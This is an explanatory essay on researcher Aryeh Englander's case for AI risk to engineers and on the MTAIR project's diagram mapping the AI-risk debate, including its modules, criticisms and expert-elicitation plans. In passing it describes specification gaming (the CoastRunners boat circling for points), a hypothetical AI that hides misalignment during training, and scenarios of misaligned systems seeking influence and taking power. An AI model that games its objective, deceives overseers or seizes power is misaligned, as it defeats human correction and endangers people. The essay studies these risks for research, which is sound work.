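# Aryeh Englander on Modeling Transformative AI Risk

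## Englander's work at the Applied Physics Laboratory and his case to engineers

Aryeh Englander is an applied mathematician and AI researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), where about 8,000 people work in science, engineering and policy analysis. The laboratory has close ties to the US government and armed forces. He studies how to make decisions under extreme uncertainty, focusing mainly on the possibility that very advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. He helped lead Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a project to map the debate over that possibility as a diagram of connected questions. He has also given talks on AI risk to working engineers, many of whom build systems for the military, space exploration and public health.

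Much of the public information about Englander's research comes from a funding application he posted in mid-2023 on Manifund, a website where donors pay for individual projects. He earned degrees in mathematics and philosophy at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and later returned for a doctorate. In August 2021 he received a grant for two years of part-time study from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. He started in computer science, intending to work on technical AI safety, but moved to the Information Systems department and to risk and decision analysis on his advisers' advice. A later grant to MTAIR from the FTX Future Fund let him do the research full-time. His advisers were Tim Oates and Jimmy Foulds at UMBC, who both specialize in machine learning, and David Krueger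 at the University of Cambridge.

He named two lines of research: general methods for making decisions in very complex and uncertain cases, and an analysis of the cruxes in the AI-risk debate, meaning the questions whose answers would change someone's conclusion. He also wanted a PhD because people in APL's circles respect the degree, and having one would help him propose projects on existential risk or influence policy analyses. His first grant was due to lapse at the end of August 2023, and he asked for between $60,000 (six months part-time) and $375,000 (two years full-time).

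As of April 2026, Englander still described himself on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI-risk debate takes place, as working at APL and pursuing the PhD. His undated Manifund profile has much the same description. Both profiles may be out of date, since his newest listed posts on LessWrong are from September 2024.

A few terms recur throughout Englander's work. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that can do essentially all human tasks and jobs, and the MTAIR map treats it as a precursor of transformative AI. In *Potential Risks From Advanced AI*, a 70-slide talk from April 2022, Englander warned that such definitions are very rough and that the differences between them would mostly not matter for his discussion. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent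 and severe loss of humanity's future potential.

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. It can arise because people specify the wrong goal. It can also arise through mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly not the one it was trained on. Englander illustrates this with human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever passed on genes, and it produced humans with a drive for sex. That drive served well enough in the ancestral environment, but humans later invented birth control, which let them satisfy the drive without passing on their genes.

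### Starting from faults in present systems

The engineers in Englander's audience have their own safety discipline, which is older than the AI safety field and is called assured autonomy or safety engineering, among other names. Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked in it, wrote in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) that its practitioners usually set safety requirements for a system, then produce evidence that the system meets them. Englander (2020), in *Talk*, told AI safety researchers that this community was much larger and better established than theirs, and that until recently the two had barely acknowledged each other. In his abstract for the Foresight Institute's *Key issues in near term AI safety research*, he wrote that AI safety researchers had started with long-term risks and were extending their work to nearer-term applications, while assurance engineers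 had started with working machines and were extending theirs to AI.

Englander could offer assurance engineers an explanation of why their own methods were becoming inadequate. He and his colleague I-Jeng Wang gave one in *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, a draft for the Institute for Assured Autonomy at Johns Hopkins. They wrote for the institute's managers, policy makers with a general knowledge of AI, and technical researchers. In the older practice, designers kept an autonomous system in a carefully controlled setting. They worked with domain experts to anticipate nearly everything that could go wrong, and designed against it. They verified the software, tested it in conditions close to the real ones, and fixed the problems they found. If they could not fix a problem, they narrowed the permitted conditions for using the system.

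Modern machine learning makes every one of these steps harder. A self-driving car in a busy city faces a wider range of situations than an autopilot does on runways and in open air, and no meeting of experts can list them all. A powerful optimizer searches so many possible solutions that it finds ones its designers never considered. Wang and Englander's example is the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which in 2016 beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game after making a move that professional observers took for a coding error. The learned models are too complex for anyone to read. Some systems keep learning after deployment, and when systems interact with one another or with people, the effects are even harder to foresee. The draft defines assurance as justified confidence that a system will perform as expected, and these difficulties already make it hard for engineers to provide that confidence,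 even without considering superintelligence.

Englander explained how he uses this material in *On presenting the case for AI risk*, which he posted in March 2022 on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site. People kept telling him how hard it was to get anyone to take AI risk seriously. This puzzled him, because his own listeners mostly agreed with him. He does not open with existential risk. He opens with the faults of the systems his listeners have now:

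- specification gaming, where a system meets the letter of its objective in a way nobody wanted;
- negative side effects, such as a robot that gets from A to B and knocks over a vase on the way;
- robustness, or how a system behaves in situations unlike its training data;
- interpretability, or whether people can understand how a system reaches its outputs;
- testing and evaluation, when there are too many unusual inputs to try;
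- security against adversaries (a few blank labels on a stop sign can make an image classifier read it as a speed limit);
- coordination failures and "races to the bottom", where companies or countries cut corners on safety because their rivals do.

One example in his slides is a program that OpenAI trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted it to race well, but they trained it to earn points, which the game awards for hitting targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly without finishing the race. The learning process had no bug. The score was a poor stand-in for what the researchers wanted, and the program optimized it well enough to exploit the difference.

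In his slides, Englander makes the same three points, in the same words, about this kind of fault and about the alignment problem as a whole: there is a gap between what people want and what they specify, a powerful optimizer can exploit that gap in unexpected ways, and on a large enough scale the results may be catastrophic. To illustrate the large scale, he imagines an AI with roughly human-level planning whose goal is to cure cancer. It concludes that the best method is to give billions of people cancer and experiment on them. It understands that humans don't want this, but goes ahead because its only goal is a cure. Englander calls the scenario a scaled-up version of behavior that researchers have already observed.

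Englander argues that today's safety problems come at least partly from the complexity of the systems, the complexity of their environments, and the tendency of powerful optimizers to find surprising solutions. Engineers are building stronger optimizers and putting them into more complex environments, so the risks should go up. He wants his listeners to draw this conclusion, and in the post he reports that they often reach it before he does.

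He then raises the objections himself, and might mention the argument that nobody would be stupid enough to deploy a really powerful system without proper safeguards. His listeners look incredulous, say they have seen that movie, and bring up well-known failures of social coordination. If the conversation continues, it turns to details such as mesa-optimization, and he writes that by then he is no longer trying to persuade them.

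Englander leaves philosophy out of his case unless the listener brings it up. He enjoys the subject but thinks leading with it, or with the importance of the long-term future, would put most of these people off. The only real pushback he remembers came when he did lead with long-term concerns, or when a listener already knew the arguments and had dismissed them. One objection was that the listener was not a utilitarian and so had no interest in effective altruism. Another was that this was all fear-mongering by nerds who read too much science fiction.

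### Why the engineers agreed

Englander offers three explanations, which he says can all be true. First, he leaves out philosophy and anything that sounds like science fiction, which avoids people's ready-made responses to those topics, and starts from problems nobody can deny because they are already here. Second, his main aim is usually to get people to do more about the safety of today's AI. He suspects that promoting only research on existential risk would be a lot harder. Third, his listeners work on systems that may end up in safety-critical or mission-critical use. They know that a system will not get deployed unless it is extremely reliable, and colleagues have told him many times that the US military is very risk-averse about this. So he only has to remind them that if they want their "cool AI toys" in the field, they need to do much more about safety. He adds that machine-learning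 researchers at a commercial startup might be much harder to persuade.

If the second and third explanations are right, the listeners are mainly agreeing that their own systems need better testing, and they would have said so anyway. Their agreement would then be little evidence that the argument persuades anyone about extinction. Englander acknowledges that his post is personal anecdote and not fully thought through. He doesn't say how many talks he gave or record what listeners believed beforehand.

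Outside evidence on the first explanation is limited but mostly supports it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes Vael Gates's interviews with around 100 AI experts, which indicated that machine-learning researchers prefer material that is technical, less philosophical and written by other machine-learning researchers. That fits Englander's hunch about philosophy, though preferring certain material is not the same as being persuaded by it. The research group AI Impacts ran something closer to a test in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It included a control argument, presented in the same way as the real ones, to measure how far people shift their answers whatever they read. Impressions from a friendly conversation have no such check. Even before seeing any argument, participants gave substantially lower probabilities of doom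 when they answered by choosing from buttons.

In the EA Forum post *The gap between systems safety engineering and AI safety*, a systems safety engineer agrees with Englander about the overlap between the two fields. The engineer writes that people who write requirements for autonomous machines meet specification gaming all the time under other names, and that the same failure shows up in frontier models as reward hacking. But the engineer also finds that many safety professionals refuse to recognize AI risk as a problem at all. This is one person's experience against Englander's, and the two may know different engineers, but it suggests that a background in safety engineering is not enough by itself to make someone easy to persuade.

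### What the commenters objected to

The post drew a warm response on the forum, along with three objections that go to the heart of the method.

One commenter had also found that people agreed easily, but said that none of them changed what they did afterward unless they were already effective altruists. A second asked Englander whether his listeners had acted differently. Englander replied that he had seen people become more interested in joining or promoting AI safety projects, though he gave no examples. He said the more important effect was a culture in which engineers think about safety. The first commenter granted that it is valuable for people to be glad somebody else is working on the problem, since that may be how a concern becomes mainstream.

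The second objection was that an organization with a safety team may become complacent and feel entitled to take more risks elsewhere. The commenter gave the example of a team working on algorithmic bias, which would probably be good if the alternative was no safety team but probably bad if the alternative was a team working on interpretability. Englander promised a post on why near-term research is worth promoting, but his EA Forum profile lists no later post on that subject. He did take the worry seriously, since a month later his slides included a "false sense of complacency" among the possible risks of focusing too much on near-term safety.

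The third objection is the most serious, though listeners who already agree seem the least likely to notice it. If faults like the boat's are to be expected in a young technology, why wouldn't engineers fix them along the way, well before they could kill everyone? Englander replied that he brings up points like this deliberately, that listeners often refute them on their own, and that if they don't, he has by then earned enough credibility to argue the matter. This is advice about running a conversation, and it doesn't answer the question. The argument from present faults establishes only that risk grows as systems become more powerful, not that it grows faster than engineers can fix the faults.

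The April 2022 slides address this objection more fully. They also depart from the order Englander recommends, putting human extinction on the seventh slide and present-day faults after it. He may have had another audience in mind, since two weeks before posting them he had asked the forum what to include in a guest lecture on existential risks. He says that fixing problems along the way could fail if the move from narrow to general AI is sudden, because there might be no warning accidents to learn from. If general AI then quickly became superintelligence, AI with abilities vastly beyond those of humans, there might be only one chance to get it right. Fixes could also fail if a system that plans well enough and knows enough about human psychology hides its misalignment during training. And the methods that work on current systems may not work on much stronger ones. He lists all of this under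 "key uncertainties" and reports only that some experts think existing safety approaches will scale up and others don't, so an engineer can reasonably doubt the second half of the talk even after accepting everything in the first.

### Near-term safety work and the NIST framework

Englander had been uneasy about near-term safety work before anyone objected to it. In June 2021 he asked the EA Forum's readers to help him weigh it and listed four considerations on each side. In its favor, some techniques might work directly on transformative AI. The work might build up tools, organizations and regulations that would be ready when needed, and it might draw others in industry, government and academia into doing the same, which was the benefit he found most plausible. It might also raise public concern. Against it, he pointed out that unsolved safety problems are a large part of what keeps AI out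 of many valuable applications. Solving them makes AI worth more to companies and governments, which speeds up its development and may set off races. If they are only partly solved, unsafe systems go into use. Governments might also become more likely to field lethal autonomous weapons.

The first of those drawbacks fits poorly with his pitch to engineers that safety work is how their systems get deployed. He also considered researchers at large organizations whose results stay secret. Their work brings fewer benefits because the solutions don't spread, but most of the harm remains because competitors see a rival pulling ahead and invest more in AI without having the safety methods. He didn't name APL, but the description is close to the kind of place where he works.

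Two months later he tried to reach many organizations at once. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, was drafting an AI Risk Management Framework, which would be voluntary guidance for people who develop, use or evaluate AI. NIST (2021) asked the public for comments and extended the deadline to September 15. In *NIST AI Risk Management Framework request for information*, posted on August 31, Englander urged forum readers to respond because NIST is important in setting standards for government and industry. Although the framework would be voluntary, *Begging pleading AI orgs to comment on NIST AI Risk* (2022) points out that NIST standards often end up in government procurement contracts, and companies that want the contracts have to meet them.

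He also sent his own comments to NIST, which published them in a joint response with Wang, James P. Howard and Katie Zaback, *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artifical Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Englander and Wang, 2021). Englander's entries on the greatest challenges begin much as his talks do, by saying that nobody can test a complex system in every situation, that deep networks are close to black boxes, and that advanced systems find solutions that satisfy the stated objective but not the intended one. He turns to catastrophic and existential risks from AI only after these points, saying that government has hardly discussed them and that decision makers often dismiss them as "science fiction" without looking at the arguments. He also complains that organizations adopt good lists of principles that end up mostly as public relations. He calls technology races between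 companies or nations "perhaps the greatest factor in AI risks", serious enough that treaties may be critical. In June, he had feared that successful safety work might make these races worse.

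## How the MTAIR project maps the debate over AI risk

The arguments Englander wanted decision makers to look at are hard to take in because they are scattered across books, papers and long forum threads and often rest on unstated assumptions. People who agree that the risk is serious can also have quite different reasons for thinking so. The MTAIR team tried to map the whole debate in one diagram and planned to add numbers to it later.

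Englander also summarized the debate much more briefly in *Does the following seem like a reasonable brief summary*, an undated question to the EA Forum that listed what informed people seemed to agree and disagree about. In his summary, most accepted that someone will probably build superintelligent AI eventually, that there is at least a decent chance it will be misaligned by default, and that a misaligned one could well be incredibly dangerous. They disagreed about how likely each of these was, how far off such AI is, how hard the problem is to solve, whether there will be enough warning, and whether rivals will need to coordinate to avoid a race. Their answers led them to anything from ignoring the problem for now to putting massive resources into it. A reader of *Link*, Englander's post sharing the question on LessWrong, objected that the list left out disagreements about how to make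 AI safe. Englander agreed, and said he had mainly been summarizing the risk. The question doesn't mention a modeling project, but MTAIR's map includes most of its items, along with the approaches to safety that the reader said were missing.

### The 2019 map and the MTAIR team

MTAIR built on a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in August 2019 with their post *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. Each box held a disputed hypothesis, a research approach or a scenario, and arrows showed which boxes favored or disfavored others. The disputed questions included whether the first general AI would behave like a single agent pursuing a goal, whether existing machine-learning methods would scale up to human level, and whether AI abilities would jump suddenly before or after that point. Cottier and Shah wanted researchers to find the source of their disagreements, and warned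 that the map was neither comprehensive nor nuanced enough to capture everyone's views.

Commenters soon noticed that the map had no box for when general AI would arrive and didn't cover deliberate misuse or whether AI researchers would be careful without being told to. One of its makers replied that they had chosen the scope partly out of personal interest, and that other people were working on larger models. In October 2021 another commenter, who had begun rebuilding the map in software that could hold probabilities, pointed out missing arrows. For example, the box for machine learning scaling up to general AI had no arrow to the box for a world with many powerful AIs.

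By then the MTAIR team had published its own version. APL paid for the first year of the project, which was titled "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" Seven people from the laboratory took part, and outside members volunteered. Afterward, the outside members had support from the Long-Term Future Fund, except for Daniel Eth, who was funded by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Englander continued under a grant from the Institute for Assured Autonomy, and the FTX Future Fund's money came later. Eth, David Manheim and Englander led the project, and Eth was in charge of combining its parts.

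David Manheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, collected the eight posts in which the team presented a preliminary model and asked for criticism. Different members wrote different parts:

| Part | Authors |
|---|---|
| Introduction | David Manheim, Aryeh Englander |
| Analogies and general priors on intelligence | Issa Rice, Sammy Martin |
| Paths to HLMI | Daniel Eth |
| Takeoff speeds and discontinuities | Sammy Martin, Daniel Eth |
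| Mesa-optimization | Ben Cottier |
| Effects of safety research | Ben Cottier |
| Failure modes | Ben Cottier, Daniel Eth, Sammy Martin |
| Expert elicitation | David Manheim |

Englander signed only the introduction, so the detail inside the modules is his colleagues' work.

### How to read the diagram

The map is an influence diagram, a chart of uncertain quantities connected by arrows. Its basic unit is the variable node, which stands for a hypothesis, a crux or some other quantity. A module is a box that opens into a smaller diagram with its own nodes. Small square nodes apply AND, OR or NOT to the values of other nodes. For example, if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires both enough hardware and the right software, an AND node joins the two.

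An arrow from A to B means that information about A changes the estimate of B. Manheim and Englander stress that A need not cause B. For instance, one node is about whether the human neocortex has a uniform structure. If it does, intelligence may run on a fairly simple algorithm, and engineers may be able to scale up something similar. Learning about the neocortex can therefore change what someone expects of a future AI system, even though the neocortex won't cause anything to happen inside that system.

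The arrows never form a loop, so software can work through the diagram from the inputs to the outputs. Eth acknowledges that this also makes the model bad at handling feedback. For example, AI that falls short of HLMI might make the economy grow, which would pay for larger AI projects, which would produce better AI, but the map doesn't capture that cycle.

The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for making and sharing quantitative decision models. It suited their plan because the diagram readers see is also the model that runs the calculations. Readers could enter their own probabilities, and the program could run a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing values for the uncertain inputs to see how the outputs vary. However, the full license was expensive, and the free version, which ran on Windows, let people view the full model but edit only small ones. The team hoped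 to share the files once the series was complete, "if not publicly, at least on request."

### From analogies to HLMI

Nobody has observed HLMI, so people argue about it by analogy with things they have observed, and the map starts with these analogies. Rice and Martin sort the arguments into five areas: human evolution, human culture, the human brain, the history of AI, and present machine learning. From these arguments and general beliefs about what intelligence is, they derive four cruxes. Two concern how hard it is to make a system slightly more intelligent, first around the level of HLMI and then beyond it. Another is whether intelligence has a practical limit not far above the human level.

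The fourth is whether progress depends mainly on the intelligence already available or on something outside it, such as experiments that take time. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that there is an outside bottleneck, which would prevent AI systems from improving one another explosively. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a later attempt to break opinions on AI risk into causal chains, records a similar argument from a speaker who holds that intelligence comes from the interaction of brain, body and environment, so self-improving AI would meet growing friction.

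Rice and Martin use a naive Bayes classifier to combine the analogies. This separates whether a claim about, say, the brain is true from how much it matters for AI, two questions that people often conflate. The user estimates how probable each claim would be if improvements were easy and if they were hard. The ratio of the two probabilities determines how far the claim shifts the odds.

The method's weakness is that it assumes the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts at even odds that improvements are easy, and thinks a uniform neocortex and a small human genome are each twice as likely if improvements are easy as if they are hard. Doubling the odds twice gives 4 to 1, or 80%. But people cite both facts as signs of a simple brain design. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 1, or about 67%.

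Eth's part of the map estimates when HLMI will arrive. He counts machines that could quickly learn human tasks as HLMI, along with those that can already do them. The hardware module divides the budget of a possible HLMI project by the price of computing power to estimate how much computing power the project could buy. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to 2021 and rises to about 1% of the richest country's economic output if a government mounts something like the Apollo program.

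Eth then sets out several routes to HLMI, including present deep learning with ordinary improvements, simulated evolution, and copying a human brain in software. Each route needs both hardware and software, and the model uses the date of whichever route succeeds first. Eth points out that picking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to give one that is too early, and that waiting for the last of several requirements tends to give one that is too late. He leaves both errors uncorrected because he doesn't know which is larger.

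The map's deep-learning route can represent opposite opinions. Some people expect HLMI soon after computers match the processing power of a brain. They can base the hardware estimate on the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and answer "no" to the question of whether environments that produce general intelligence are rare. People who think deep learning will never produce HLMI can answer "yes", or assume that training would need at least as much computation as evolution did.

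These estimates take an inside view, built from the causal steps of the case. Eth adds an outside view, which compares HLMI with other ambitious scientific projects. His example uses nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer, which together had two successes in about 88 years of effort, or 2.3% a year. The longer a project has failed, the harder it probably is, so the yearly chance of success should fall over time. Eth sets it at 1/(*Y* + *m*), where *Y* is the number of years people have already tried. He chooses *m* so that, at the start, there is a 50% chance of success within the time the base rate implies, here about 44 years. Counting from 1956, when AI research arguably began, *Y* was 66 in 2022, so the chance for that year was 1/110, or about 0.9%. Eth calls the example dubious because three projects are a tiny sample and people dispute which ones belong in it. The model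 combines this kind of estimate with the inside view, using weights that users can also dispute.

### From HLMI to catastrophe

"Takeoff" usually refers to what happens once AI reaches roughly human level. Martin and Eth split it into four linked questions: whether AI systems improve themselves in an intelligence explosion, whether abilities jump suddenly around HLMI, how fast the economy then grows, and whether HLMI is spread among many systems or concentrated in a few. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats takeoff speed as a crux, and notes that AI could accelerate inside laboratories before it has much effect on the economy. In that case, people who measure takeoff by abilities could disagree with people who measure it by economic growth about whether it had begun.

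Cottier's mesa-optimization module concerns systems that learn the wrong goal in training. In *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* he gives the example of an algorithm meant to find the shortest way out of any maze. Every door in the training mazes is red, including the exit, so the algorithm may learn to search for red doors. In a new maze, it would then search efficiently for red doors instead of the exit.

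The last modules combine all this. As Cottier, Eth and Martin explain in *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, misaligned HLMI results if three conditions hold: someone builds HLMI, nobody has found a way to align it beforehand, and people can't correct its faults as they appear. Some safety research therefore aims to get the goal right on the first try, while other research aims to make systems corrigible, which means that people can correct them. If a system isn't corrigible, the outcome depends on whether it hides its faults and how fast it is improving. Englander's slides give the same reply to engineers who expect to fix problems along the way, and the model includes it as one part of a larger argument.

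The MTAIR map ends at two kinds of situation that would make a catastrophe very likely, because the catastrophe itself could happen in too many ways to model. In one, called catastrophically misaligned HLMI, a single AI project or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition, and has aims that lead to disaster. These aims can be the AI's or those of the people directing it, so this part of the map covers some of the misuse that the 2019 map left out.

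As an upper bound on the lead a project would need, the authors suppose that it simply outgrows the rest of the world until it produces more than half of global output. They think a much smaller lead might be enough, since Hitler took over Germany mostly by manipulating its political system, without first owning most of its economy.

In loss of control, nobody gains such an advantage, and humanity loses its hold on the future in one of three ways:

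- a slow-rolling catastrophe, in which many systems pursue poor stand-ins for what people want, much as the boat-racing program pursued points;
- a correlated automation failure, in which misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from humans;
- "extreme Moloch," in which AI serves its users well, but competition among the users destroys most of what they value.

The first two require misaligned AI and probably a society too dependent on it to switch it off. Solving the technical alignment problem would not prevent the third, because it requires neither.

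### A worked example

Manheim and Englander trace a chain through the map to show how one disagreement affects another. Whether HLMI is agent-like, meaning that it pursues goals of its own accord, affects how likely it is to modify itself or design successors. That affects the chance of a very fast takeoff, which affects the chance of catastrophe. They attach no numbers to these steps, so the numbers below are invented, and the self-modification step is combined with the takeoff step.

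Suppose there is a 60% chance that HLMI is agent-like. A fast takeoff has a 30% chance if it is and a 5% chance if it isn't. Catastrophe has a 40% chance after a fast takeoff and a 10% chance otherwise. Then:

P(fast takeoff) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20

P(catastrophe) = 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.16

Now suppose a skeptic puts the chance of agent-like HLMI at 10% and accepts every other number. The chance of a fast takeoff falls to 7.5%, and the chance of catastrophe to 12.25%. The two people's estimates of catastrophe differ by less than four points, even though they disagree widely about whether HLMI will be agent-like. If one were certain that it would be and the other certain that it wouldn't, their estimates would still be only 19% and 11.5%. Takeoff speed matters much more with these numbers, since the chance of catastrophe is 40% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it isn't.

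Agency would probably matter more in the real map, because it also affects whether an AI seeks influence, and influence-seeking has its own arrows to the bad outcomes. How much more depends on the numbers. The diagram alone shows which questions are connected but not how strongly, and a group of many arrows may matter less than a single arrow elsewhere.

### Criticisms and missing numbers

In a section of their introduction titled "The Model is (Already) Wrong," Manheim and Englander asked readers to say where. One commenter discussed a node on whether machine learning shows easy gains in intelligence. A "yes" counts as evidence that gains will still be easy at the level of HLMI, and so for a faster takeoff. But some people think that present methods are a dead end and that one great insight is missing. They would answer "no" and still expect very fast progress once somebody has the insight.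 A team member replied that the takeoff module has a separate place for key breakthroughs. These people can record their view there, but their "no" will still shift the estimate toward a slower takeoff unless they also change how much weight it gets.

Another reader proposed training a neural network on recordings of human brain activity, a method that falls between several of Eth's routes. According to the reply, the model "isn't great at handling approaches that are intermediate between different methods." One commenter questioned whether every node was a crux, asking if anyone's forecast really depended on when Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing power, would end. The answer was that few people would put it that way, but some hold views that imply it.

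The authors had found larger gaps themselves. Cottier, Eth and Martin wrote that their loss-of-control logic was too black-and-white, didn't allow for recovery from a temporary loss, and left out a world in which some systems are aligned and others aren't. Their links between safety research and outcomes were only approximate. The series didn't cover the unfinished module on whether HLMI will be an agent, although agency is the first step in the introduction's example.

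The team wanted outsiders to challenge the model's structure, but the size of the work and the lack of an accessible graph also made that very hard. One admirer thought the series was underrated because it was long and dense, and suggested an interactive website where people could open each part and enter their own numbers. In a reply collected in *All of Aryeh Englander's Comments + Replies*, Englander said that the model could already do most of this and that the team had built a dashboard for it, but that Analytica's web version was clunky and buggy. A later reader searched the posts and the final report for an expandable graph, or even a legible picture of the whole graph, and found neither.

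The final report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, appeared in June 2022 and follows the same course, from analogies to loss of control. Its abstract describes software that "can incorporate probability estimates" but mentions no estimates from experts. In the 2021 discussion, Englander's team said it had not yet done much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation, the structured questioning of experts that was supposed to supply the numbers. The team seems never to have added them to the full map. Englander and his colleagues published a probability model in 2023, but they started from Joe Carlsmith's much shorter argument.

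The map succeeded as an inventory of the debate. Someone who doubts one step can use it to see which later conclusions depend on that step. But the team also wanted to calculate the probability of a catastrophe and compare ways of preventing one, and for that it needed numbers.

### Automating the work

The team built the map by hand, from a literature review, its own understanding and feedback from researchers. Although more than a dozen people were involved, nobody had time to look into some areas properly. The debate also kept changing, so any finished part would need revising.

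In the thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to use language models for much of this work. Meyer's system, AMTAIR, turns a written argument into a Bayesian network, a loop-free diagram like MTAIR's with a conditional probability attached to each step. A language model first identifies the claims and arranges them by how they depend on one another, then extracts probabilities for the claims and adds them to the structure. In the *Preface*, Meyer credits Manheim, Englander and their collaborators with showing that such modeling was possible, "even if arduously manual."

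Meyer tested the system on texts that included Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, and writes that it reduced weeks of manual work to minutes. But Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary, so the gain in speed is better established than the accuracy. Carlsmith's argument is also a fairly easy case, because he had already divided it into steps and given each a probability. The forum threads that MTAIR drew on are much less orderly, and many contain no probabilities. A language model can guess what probabilities the writers would have given, but someone would have to ask the writers to check those guesses.

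## Using expert judgment when experts disagree

The MTAIR team had planned to get its numbers from experts. The usual method is to show experts a model, ask whether its structure is right, have them give a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity, and average their answers. In the last post of the 2021 series, Manheim explained why the team wouldn't start that way. Averaging works when people agree on what the question is, but people in the AI-risk debate dispute the terms and how the questions fit together, as well as the numbers.

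Suppose one expert expects HLMI in 2040, counting only office work, and another expects it in 2060, counting physical work too. The average, 2050, is not a forecast for either definition. Manheim's own example was whether mesa-optimizers will emerge. Researchers disagree about what the term covers, so their answers are about different claims. People who aren't already worried about the problem probably can't give a useful answer, which biases the result.

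### Sorting cards before asking for numbers

Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble were working on interviews that would first establish how each expert thinks about the subject. Their main method, pile sorting, comes from sociology and anthropology:

1. The interviewer presents a set of movable cards, each with a term related to AI or AI safety, and asks the expert to group them in whatever way seems useful.
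2. The expert talks through the choices and doubts while sorting, adds cards for anything missing, and copies any card that belongs in several groups.
3. The interviewer asks what the terms mean to the expert, why certain cards are together, how they relate, and whether other people would agree.
4. The team keeps its notes and the final arrangement, and compares them with those of other experts.

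The method should reveal when two experts use the same word to mean different things, before anyone asks them for a forecast. It doesn't produce probabilities. Manheim hadn't worked out how to present the results except through long qualitative discussion, and the team had tested the method only on its own members.

No results from outside experts seem to have followed. This matters because MTAIR worked from the literature, while many opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs, according to *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a separate set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts. After leading an AI forecasting project for about a year, Englander had already said on the EA Forum that "properly done elicitations are hard" and that the field needed people with professional training in them.

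*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* explains disagreement in much the same way. People who disagree often build their views from different basic concepts, so one person may see a single question where another sees two. The paper proposes that each expert draw a tree of the questions that matter and that the others put their own probabilities on it. The only trial it reports was a very small contest at a 2023 conference, which measured how informative people's questions were, not whether experts came to understand one another.

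### How far to trust the answers

Even clear answers would leave the problem of how much to rely on them. Manheim planned to add "meta-uncertainties" to the model, meaning things a decision maker should consider that don't correspond to any particular question about AI:

- how reliable long-term forecasting is in general;
- how reliable expert elicitation is, and this elicitation in particular;
- whether the model has the right structure;
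- whether its authors chose the right cases for comparison;
- cognitive biases;
- unknown unknowns.

Someone who distrusts long-term forecasts would then give the model's result less weight, and the rest of the weight has to go to some other estimate. Suppose the model's estimate of the risk is 16% and a user gives it half the weight. The combined estimate is 9% if the user would otherwise have said 2%, and 28% if the user would otherwise have said 40%. So distrusting the model is not by itself a reason to think the risk is low.

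Manheim also left open who counts as an expert. AI safety researchers are the obvious choice for disputed definitions, but other questions may be better answered by machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists. A field's leading researchers have the most useful views but also the least time to share them. They may also be better at proposing ideas than at predicting, in which case generalist forecasters should perhaps supply the numbers.

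### Englander's ranges and his case for deference

Englander faced the same problem in forming his own views. In June 2022, in *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, he wrote that he really didn't know how plausible an AI catastrophe was. He leaned toward at least a decent chance that, within 10 to 40 years, AI would match or exceed humans at tasks such as long-term strategic planning, scientific research and social manipulation, and he put the probability between 5% and 95%. He put the chance of a permanent catastrophe, if such AI arrived, between 0.1% and 95%.

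The ranges are so wide because of epistemic modesty, which roughly means giving weight to expert opinion instead of relying on one's own reading of the arguments. Englander reasoned that people at least as smart as he was, who knew more and had thought about the question longer, still disagreed with him. His view also kept changing with whatever he was reading. But he had trouble identifying the experts. AI safety researchers chose their field because they were worried, while many critics from outside it clearly hadn't considered the arguments they were attacking.

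He therefore listed what would change his estimates. He would notice if someone with clear expertise had carefully considered the other side, especially if that person broke with close colleagues. He would also listen to reasons for trusting one group of experts over another, such as evidence of bias. An argument about AI itself probably wouldn't move him much unless it came with an explanation of why the experts who disagreed had failed to consider it. Many of his past changes of mind had come from discovering he had misunderstood what a dispute was about.

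Englander gave particular weight to skeptics' concessions. In his reading, many skeptics accepted much of what the worried side claimed, which was a large part of why his upper bounds were so high. He invited readers to show him where he had misread them. These concessions are weaker evidence than they look, since a skeptic can accept most steps of an argument and reject the one that matters most.

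A commenter objected that the experts didn't understand each other. In recent debates, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Robin Hanson had not even represented their opponents' positions faithfully, so somebody would first have to get them to identify where they really disagreed. Englander replied that decisions have to be made anyway, and that he was studying whether reasonable estimates were possible when experts couldn't be brought to do this. The commenter thought this approach would probably be worse than getting the experts to work through their disagreement together.

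### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the commenter's remedy in April and May 2023, and described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters (people with excellent records at prediction) and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

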